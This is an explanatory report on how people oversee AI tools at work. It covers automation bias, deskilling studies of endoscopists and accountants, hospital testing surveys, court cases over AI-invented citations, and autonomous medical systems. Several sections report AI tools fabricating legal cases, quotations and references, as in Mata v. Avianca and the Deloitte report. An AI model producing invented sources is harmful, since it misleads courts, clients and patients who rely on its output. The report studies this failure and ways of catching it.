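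Laboratory experiments are good at showing that people can make an obvious mistake because a tool suggested it, but much worse at predicting how often this happens at work. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases, and half the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial contained errors.

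These experiments also often use an unusual mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, while radiologists in the Swedish screening trial found cancer in about 6 women per 1,000. Readers who expect cancer in half the images may well look harder and flag more cases as suspicious.

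We don't know which way these differences push the results. People who see a tool fail every few minutes have reason to become suspicious, so they might trust a more accurate tool even more. But nobody in an experiment can be sued, and a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, so professionals might rely on a tool less in practice. In the Kenyan clinics, where officers often failed to follow sound alerts fully, trusting the tool too little was the bigger problem.

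An organisation can get a more relevant answer by planting known errors in the AI outputs that its own staff review. If an audit firm plants five a month in one team's work, after a year it will have 60 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about 13 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect a small decline, but it would reveal a fall from 50% to 20%. The firm should also review a sample of the changes staff made to outputs that were already correct, because planted errors show only whether staff trust the tool too much.

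Planted errors may also make reviewers more careful, since they let a firm give immediate feedback. In daily work, nobody usually knows straight away whether a reviewer was right. Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* reports that Shaw and Nave combined feedback after each answer with performance incentives, and that participants then overruled 42% of wrong AI answers instead of 20%. The article comes from a company that sells checking software for lawyers. Because more than half of the wrong answers still got through, a firm that plants errors needs to keep a list of them and remove any that remain before someone signs the work.

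## Before-and-after studies of skill loss

To find out whether staff could still do their job without a tool, researchers measure their unaided work before introducing the tool and again later. Planted errors show only how well staff check the tool's output. The main weakness of the before-and-after method is that other changes between the two measurements can look like a loss of skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

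*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the colonoscopy video. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who carry out colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 procedures and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The centres installed the software in late 2021 for a randomised trial. It then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the software. They compared unaided procedures from roughly the three months before installation with those from roughly the three months after.

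| | Before, unaided | After, unaided | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who ran the study and suspects that over-reliance on AI partly caused the decline.

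Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, before and after (an average of 0.062 and 0.063 per procedure), so most of the adenomas they missed were probably less serious. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the study could not rule out a rise or fall of up to about half.

The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall. Their rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It could explain why rates fell more for some doctors and centres than for others, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall average.

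### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wonders whether the doctors had instead changed their habits.

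The patients also changed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men should have raised detection, and detection was still lower after they adjusted for age and sex. The age change was probably too small to matter much. Doctors found adenomas in about 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so if the share of older patients fell by 5 percentage points, detection would fall by about 1 point.

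Unrecorded changes are harder to rule out. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come. They also did not know how long the doctors spent examining patients, which would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

The results with AI suggest that something besides lost skill was involved. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI software raised detection by an average of 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been about 36%, but it was 25%. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection with or without the software. But over-reliance could do the same if doctors had stopped searching for themselves, so the cause remains uncertain.

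The researchers described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They were replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, published under the study's own title.

### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with an AI tool called GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

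| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it (95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher). The Polish estimate was a 31% drop in the odds, which is outside this range, but that estimate is also uncertain, and a smaller drop would fit both studies.

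Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since it did not help them find more polyps. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, the Norwegian study would not have detected the same problem.

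Doctors at one centre in Japan kept alternating between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched procedures over three years and found no decline in unaided detection, so alternating does not always cause a decline. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software.

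The Japanese study also raised the question of whether adenoma detection is the right measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI. They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. Differences between the patients seem a more likely explanation, but if Henry and East are right, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could rise while their patients became less safe.

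### Did earlier trials use a weakened control group?

In the Polish figures, the software looks helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. After its introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent gain of about 3 points. Before that, they had found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures, about 3 points more than they later found with AI.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, and his co-authors think this could have affected earlier randomised trials. If doctors use the software on some patients and become less careful with the rest, the control group no longer receives normal care. The trial still measures the difference between the two groups, but that difference is larger than what a hospital would gain by introducing the software.

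One way to avoid this problem is to compare hospitals that have the tool with hospitals that don't. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes such a comparison, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at sites that didn't. This is better evidence of a real benefit, because reliance on the software cannot have weakened doctors who did not have it. The gain is about half the 8-point average in the earlier trials, as we would expect if Mori is right. Another possible reason is that doctors may not have used the software in every procedure.

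### Accountants who could no longer do the task

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of skill loss, at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. The firm used software to track the value of its clients' buildings, machines and other fixed assets. This task is difficult because company accounts and tax returns can follow different rules. For a €100,000 machine, the accounts might write off €10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, the accounts have written off €20,000 and the tax return €43,750, and someone has to track the difference for every asset.

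After seven years, the firm replaced the software with a less automated system to simplify its IT. The accountants then found that they had forgotten how to do the work. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients. Staff had to relearn the task by doing it.

Nobody noticed the loss while the software was running because the work was still getting done. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which growing trust in the software led staff to pay less attention to what it was doing, practise less and check its output less carefully. That made them even more dependent on it. One accountant said that with automation you don't really "contemplate the deep origin of things".

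The researchers discovered the skill loss by accident in late 2016, when they were interviewing staff about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling. The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left his team unprepared, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024).

This case covers a single firm, and the evidence comes from interviews after the event. Lenharo (2026) also points out in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the software wasn't AI. Nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, so the case cannot show how much skill they lost or how quickly. But unlike the Polish study, it leaves little doubt that people lost the ability to do a task.

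### Pilots, mechanics and lawyers

Researchers on skill loss often cite aviation, but their evidence concerns pilots, not mechanics. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite work that links some crashes instead to pilots having become worse at keeping track of what the aircraft was doing and responding when the automation failed.

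A mechanic might similarly forget how to carry out an inspection or lose the judgement to recognise unusual damage. The research on pilots does not show how fast either would happen, and the studies of endoscopists and accountants provide little evidence of how quickly lawyers would lose the ability to research a question unaided. An airline that plans to return to manual inspections when a monitor fails would need to test its own mechanics.

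### Losing a skill and never learning it

In a Guardian article summarised in 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that trainees face a worse problem than experienced professionals losing their skills. A doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses themselves, and they learned from the ones they missed. Now a chatbot can give them a nearly complete list straight away.

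Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the assistant's work. The trial covered only one task, so it does not show whether engineers who use AI every day would eventually catch up.

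The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse, but they may have improved less than they would have without AI. On average, their procedures after AI took place about 17 months later than those before it. The study had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it cannot show how much the seven doctors would otherwise have improved in that time. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the final stage.

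### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have always given up skills that technology made unnecessary, and keeping an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call this change "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining or to decide which growths matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to.

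This argument works if the tool is always available, if its failures are obvious, and if nobody needs the old skill to check it.

Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire warns in the Science Media Centre's collection that a cyber-attack could suddenly take AI support away. Brief outages may do little harm, though. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its software is down for 20 of them. If the Polish estimate is right, doctors would miss adenomas in about one extra patient. If the software raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points, as in the veterans' hospitals, they would find adenomas in about 39 extra patients during the other 980 procedures. The calculation is less favourable in an emergency department, where patients can't wait for the system to come back. It also doesn't cover permanent withdrawal, as happened at the accounting firm.

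Failures are often less obvious than a blank screen. If the software and the doctor both miss a polyp, nobody knows that anything went wrong. This is a particular concern with flat growths called sessile serrated lesions, for which AI's benefits are smaller or inconsistent, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. In accounting, a small depreciation error can build up for years before anyone notices, and by then it is hard to trace.

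The hardest condition to meet is that nobody needs the skill to check the tool. A calculator meets it because anyone who doubts the answer can use another calculator, but a professional who has to sign the result usually needs the skill to check it. In Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion in entry level*, the consultant Joy Taylor asks how well accountants who have never done the work could evaluate an AI's results. A firm could keep a few specialists for this and let everyone else lose the skill, but then the specialists would be doing the checking instead of the person who signs.

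### Does unaided practice help?

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling "AI-off" periods, in real work or simulation, and keeping separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to regularly handle some cases without AI, and compare this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots occasionally fly by hand.

There is little evidence that scheduled practice without AI prevents skill loss. The Polish doctors did almost half their procedures without AI after it arrived. If their skills really declined, switching the software off on some days was not enough to protect them. The Japanese doctors also did about half their procedures without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution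 against deskilling right now".

Doctors who practice on real patients without the software will also miss some adenomas it would have helped them find. If the software raises the detection rate by 4 percentage points, this will happen to about four patients in every 100 procedures done without it. Simulation avoids this, and a trainer can tell the doctor immediately what they missed.

Regular testing is easier to justify, but ordinary patient records are a poor way to test an individual doctor. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of 100 unaided procedures, the figure is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. A hospital would need about 820 procedures before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. It could collect that many for a whole department but not for most individual doctors.

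A hospital could test individual doctors on recorded procedures in which experts have already marked every polyp. Doctors may concentrate harder during a test than on a busy afternoon, so a good score would show that they still have the skill, but not that they always use it. The hospital should give the first test before it introduces the software, because without a baseline it couldn't tell whether a doctor who later scored poorly had lost the skill or had never been very good at it.

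## Surveys and failure reports: what adopters do in practice

Regulators and professional bodies mostly agree that people should test a tool before relying on it and keep checking it afterwards. Surveys show how many organisations say they do this, and failure reports show some of what happens when people skip either step.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures come from a yearly survey that the American Hospital Association runs with US government funding. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. These figures cover software linked to the patient record that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, so they leave out most chatbots.

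Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least a few for bias and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few after introduction. Fewer hospitals had done this for most or all of their models. 71% had tested that many for accuracy, 57% had tested them for bias and 58% had evaluated or monitored them after introduction.

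The breakdown by type of hospital appears to use this stricter count:

| | Use predictive AI | Users that test most or all models for accuracy | For bias | After introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a group seems to matter more than size, probably because a group can share the cost of specialists. A study of the 2023 survey, described in Healthcare Dive, also suggests that money helps hospitals run such tests. Independent hospitals test less, but they also use the software less, so by these figures about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without confirming that they had tested most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of hospitals in a group.

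In 2024, 51% of hospitals (2,253) responded. The researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences in size, ownership and region. Weighting can't correct the results if hospitals with a good testing programme were more willing to reply. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked about AI again in this year's survey.

### What a "yes" can hide

The people who answered were usually chief information officers. They had to state what share of their models had been evaluated on data from "your hospital or health system". For accuracy, 15% answered "don't know", which leaves about 3% who answered "none". The answers about monitoring were similar. So when a hospital could not report any testing, it was usually because the person in charge of the technology did not know whether any had been done, and the doctors using it may not have known either.

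Nearly three-quarters of hospitals named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. That could mean careful oversight, or that each group assumes another is doing the work.

A "yes" does not show how many patients a test covered or whether anyone acted on the result. A hospital in a group can count a test done at a sister hospital, even though the same cut-off may not suit both. A hospital could also answer "yes" after testing only its appointment scheduler, while using an unchecked sepsis predictor. Many hospitals probably used Epic's first sepsis model unchecked.

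Researchers can also get very different results from the same survey answers. According to MedTech Dive, a study in Health Affairs found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had evaluated them. Chang and colleagues report that 80% had evaluated their models for accuracy that year. The Health Affairs study probably counted only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, a share Chang and colleagues put at 63%.

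### Doctors, lawyers and accountants

The American Medical Association found in its 2026 survey that over 80% of responding physicians used AI professionally, about double the share in 2023. Becker's Physician Leadership gives the sample as 1,692 physicians but describes the figure as "awareness or use", which is a weaker claim. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians could skip questions, so the sample size varies by topic. Physicians interested in AI may also have been more likely to take part.

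Four in five doctors use AI, but mostly to write notes and summarise documents rather than to diagnose. Nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. A wrong summary of a treatment guideline could affect a patient as much as a wrong risk score, but the doctor may not think of the summariser as a diagnostic tool that needs testing.

Figures for lawyers are older. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, cites the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, in which 30% of respondents used AI. Accuracy was their most common concern, at 75%. The share using AI is probably much higher now.

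In auditing, regulators have questioned firms rather than individuals. In 2024 firms told the US regulator they made only limited use of generative AI, and the largest UK firms did not measure whether their tools improved audits. In aircraft maintenance, the regulator knows which operators base inspections on monitoring data because operators need its authorisation to do so. Neither source would show whether an accountant or mechanic privately asks a chatbot for help.

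### AI that reaches the work without approval

The hospital survey has a similar gap. It covers only models whose output appears in the patient record system or in an app opened from it, so it misses doctors' use of chatbots on their phones.

Staff can get AI answers from a search engine even if their employer approves every AI product it buys. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

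Approved tools also produce false information. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up sources. The tools tested are now out of date, but lawyers are still submitting errors from products made for them. Vaquill examined 587 US court decisions that involved lawyers and AI-invented material, of which only 117 named the tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. Banning ChatGPT alone would have prevented only some of these cases.

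### Invented citations, from *Mata* to *Ayinde*

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) became the standard example of this failure. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, he found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules "impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys".

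Two years later, the High Court dealt with two English cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Abbasi (2025) sets out the facts in *Responsible Legal Augmentation*.

In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister cited five invented cases on behalf of a homeless man. One carried the reference number of a real case about business rates, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the mistake. Her explanations varied, and one involved Google searches that may have returned AI summaries. A judge ordered her and the law centre she worked with to pay £2,000 each, and referred both to their regulators.

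*Al-Haroun* was an £89.4 million claim against a bank. The claimant's witness statement cited 45 authorities, of which 18 did not exist. He had found them himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on his research without checking it.

The High Court held that the "critical safeguard" is to check any AI output against an authoritative source, but it did not ban AI. A tax tribunal had suggested telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this reduced the risk materially, since it still relies on the tool to catch its own errors. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, but warned other lawyers not to expect the same treatment.

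### What the count of cases shows

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had listed 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged.

The total includes many cases in which no court punished a lawyer. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64 of 100 UK entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers. His list includes suspected and disputed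 cases, and he warns that it does not show which group makes more errors.

US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by mid-October 2026. But Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

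Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent quarters. His database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of these, so the rest were probably older decisions that he added late.

Even a complete count would not give an error rate, because it depends on three things:

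recorded cases = filings that use AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that a court notices and writes about

The count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If AI use stayed the same and courts noticed the same proportion of errors, the share of AI-assisted filings with an invented citation also fell by 19%. If AI use grew by half, that share fell by about 46%. But the count could also have fallen because courts noticed fewer errors, even if people made just as many.

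Errors may well be getting harder to notice. A judge can quickly find out that a cited case does not exist, but has to read a real one to see that it does not support the argument. In *Zzaman*, the tax case behind the tribunal's suggestion, a man representing himself used AI and cited several real cases, none of which supported his points.

Researchers can measure the error rate if they check everything instead of waiting for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025. Since the 111 million include references from other years, the rate for 2025 must have been higher than about 1 in 750. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the invented references.

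A court could estimate how many filings contain invented citations by checking every citation in a small random sample. If it found none in 300 filings, it could rule out a rate above about 1%. Lawyers would learn more about how common the problem is from this check than from another hundred entries in a database.

### Why a known duty has not stopped the errors

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without appropriate independent checking may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion also requires managers to set clear policies on the use of AI.

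The opinion leaves room for error by treating a lawyer's good experience with a tool as a reason to check less, although it also calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". The National Law Review finds this inconsistent, since experience with last week's version may not apply to this week's. It would be simpler and better to have someone look up every citation in a court filing, whatever produced it.

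The duty also has no effect on most of the people in the databases, because they are not lawyers. They still answer to the court, but many may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they may not have easy access to a legal database where they could check.

Lawyers who know the rule can still be careless. Checking takes some of the time the tool saved, and lawyers who skip it usually face no consequences. O'Mahony, a barrister, adds that people are used to computers, such as calculators, that follow instructions exactly, and tend to assume that a fluent answer comes from something that has thought about the question. He suggests an independent body to assess AI tools for lawyers. Its assessments would help lawyers choose a tool, but they would still have to check each citation.

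Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had adopted written rules on AI and trained more than 200 staff. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed a document with quotations that did not appear in the real cases he cited. When he learned of this, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

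Even when a policy requires checking, someone can still file an unchecked document. A firm could require a second person to open each cited case and initial a list before anyone files the document. Aircraft maintenance has a similar rule that nobody may return an aircraft to service without the record entry. The initials would show who was supposed to read each case, though they would not prove that the person had read it properly.

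### Invented references in consulting reports

Consultants have made the same mistake in work that no judge or opposing lawyer checks. In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report on the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher spotted the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model.

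As in the court cases, nobody can have compared every reference with its source before Deloitte delivered the report, though other review may have taken place. The client did not catch the errors before publication either.

Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, reports a similar failure at another large accounting firm. Deloitte and KPMG both certify their audit tools in the UK, but certifying a tool does not check the documents people write with it. These failures also did not occur in audits. Auditors' working papers are mostly confidential, so an outsider would have had much less chance of finding an invented reference in them.

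### What aviation reports

Aviation regulators require the industry to report its own failures. US airlines must report listed failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration within 96 hours. In the European Union, staff have 72 hours to report listed occurrences, and the law protects them from punishment for most honest mistakes. Operators also record flight hours, so regulators can calculate failures per hour and see whether a part is failing more often.

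Lawyers have weaker reasons to report their own errors. A lawyer who admits to citing an invented case in an old filing risks a penalty for a mistake that might have stayed hidden. Courts try to encourage honesty, though this risk remains. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another federal appeals court told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponent immediately.

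Mandatory reporting has limits too, since people can report only what they notice. The cracked Super Puma gears gave almost no sign before they broke. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on monitoring systems partly addresses this problem, because some operators must also report faults the monitor missed.

A law firm could keep a similar record with little extra work. Whoever checks a citation before filing could note whether it is real and whether it supports the point. If staff check 2,000 citations in a year and catch 12 bad ones, the firm knows that about 0.6% of its draft citations were wrong, and it has a baseline for judging the next version of the tool.

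## Medical systems already allowed to act without case-by-case review

A few medical AI systems are autonomous, so their results take effect without a clinician reviewing each one. One checks for eye disease in people with diabetes, and another can rule out suspected skin cancer in British patients. In Utah, companies are testing systems that renew or write prescriptions, and physicians check fewer cases as the total number grows. The evidence behind these systems varies widely.

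### Eye screening since 2018

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices. Doctors recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that primary care clinics can use to check for this damage without an eye specialist. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software advises either referral to a specialist or another test in 12 months. If the clinic cannot get usable photographs, it refers the patient.

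*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at 10 primary care clinics on 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic retinopathy. Trained photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them. The trial compared the software's results with those grades, which came from a better examination than the clinics could have given.

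| | Target set beforehand | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR beat both targets, but only 198 participants in the analysis had the disease, so its true sensitivity could be a few points below 85%. The targets and the outside graders are especially important because Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

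If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease, these results imply that the system would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 patients without the disease. Missing 13 in 100 might be unacceptable if IDx-DR replaced a specialist, but for many patients the alternative is no examination. A patient who returns a year later gets another chance at detection, although the software may miss the same kind of damage again.

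The FDA restricted the system to adults aged 22 or over who have not been diagnosed with the disease, and to one model of camera. Patients with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision should see a specialist instead. These restrictions limit the system's use to patients like those in the trial.

The company accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when a clinic uses it as intended. The American Medical Association has supported this arrangement for autonomous AI since 2019. The arrangement makes sense because the clinic's doctor may be unable to read a retinal photograph. The clinic still has to take the photographs properly and act on the result.

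Later research suggests that the main benefit is getting more people tested. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a normal referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 64% of those with an abnormal AI result then saw an eye specialist.

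Clinics have been slow to adopt such systems. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that only two uses of AI had passed 10,000 claims by mid-2023. Diabetic eye screening was one of them, but 10,000 claims is very few for a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

### Clearing patients of skin cancer

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions. National Health Service hospitals use it for patients urgently referred by their family doctors with suspected skin cancer. At first, a dermatologist also checked any lesions DERM judged harmless. Some hospitals later dropped this second check, so they can now discharge certain patients on DERM's assessment alone.

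In 2025 DERM received European certification as a Class III device, the highest risk class. The same year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service, supported its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence is how well DERM works on black and brown skin. NICE's approach is similar to controlled service introduction in aviation, where a monitor can receive credit before all the service data have been collected.

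In an invented example, a hospital lets software clear skin lesions without a second read by a dermatologist. Of 10,000 referred lesions, 600 are cancers. The software clears 4,000 lesions, including 18 of the cancers. About 99.6% of the cleared lesions are harmless, but so were 94% of all the referred lesions. If dermatologists reread all 4,000 and spotted half the missed cancers, they would find 9, or one for about every 440 lesions. The hospital has to decide whether those hours would save more patients elsewhere, for example by shortening the wait for people whose lesions look dangerous.

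Dropping the second read also makes the software's errors harder to count. Laboratories examine the lesions that surgeons remove, but most cleared lesions stay on the patient. A hospital may not learn of a missed melanoma until the patient comes back, and the patient may go to a different hospital instead. The hospital could keep rereading a random sample of cleared lesions, but if 4,000 cleared lesions included 18 cancers, a sample of 200 would contain about one cancer.

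### Prescribing pilots in Utah

Utah can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI products. In January 2026 it let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore did not first have to pass a trial like IDx-DR's.

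Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the current prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, such as one with a different dose. If it finds one, it refers the case to a physician.
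3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician.

The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician.

In October, Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin. Both pilots loosen review by counting cases:

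| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 | First 100 |
| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |

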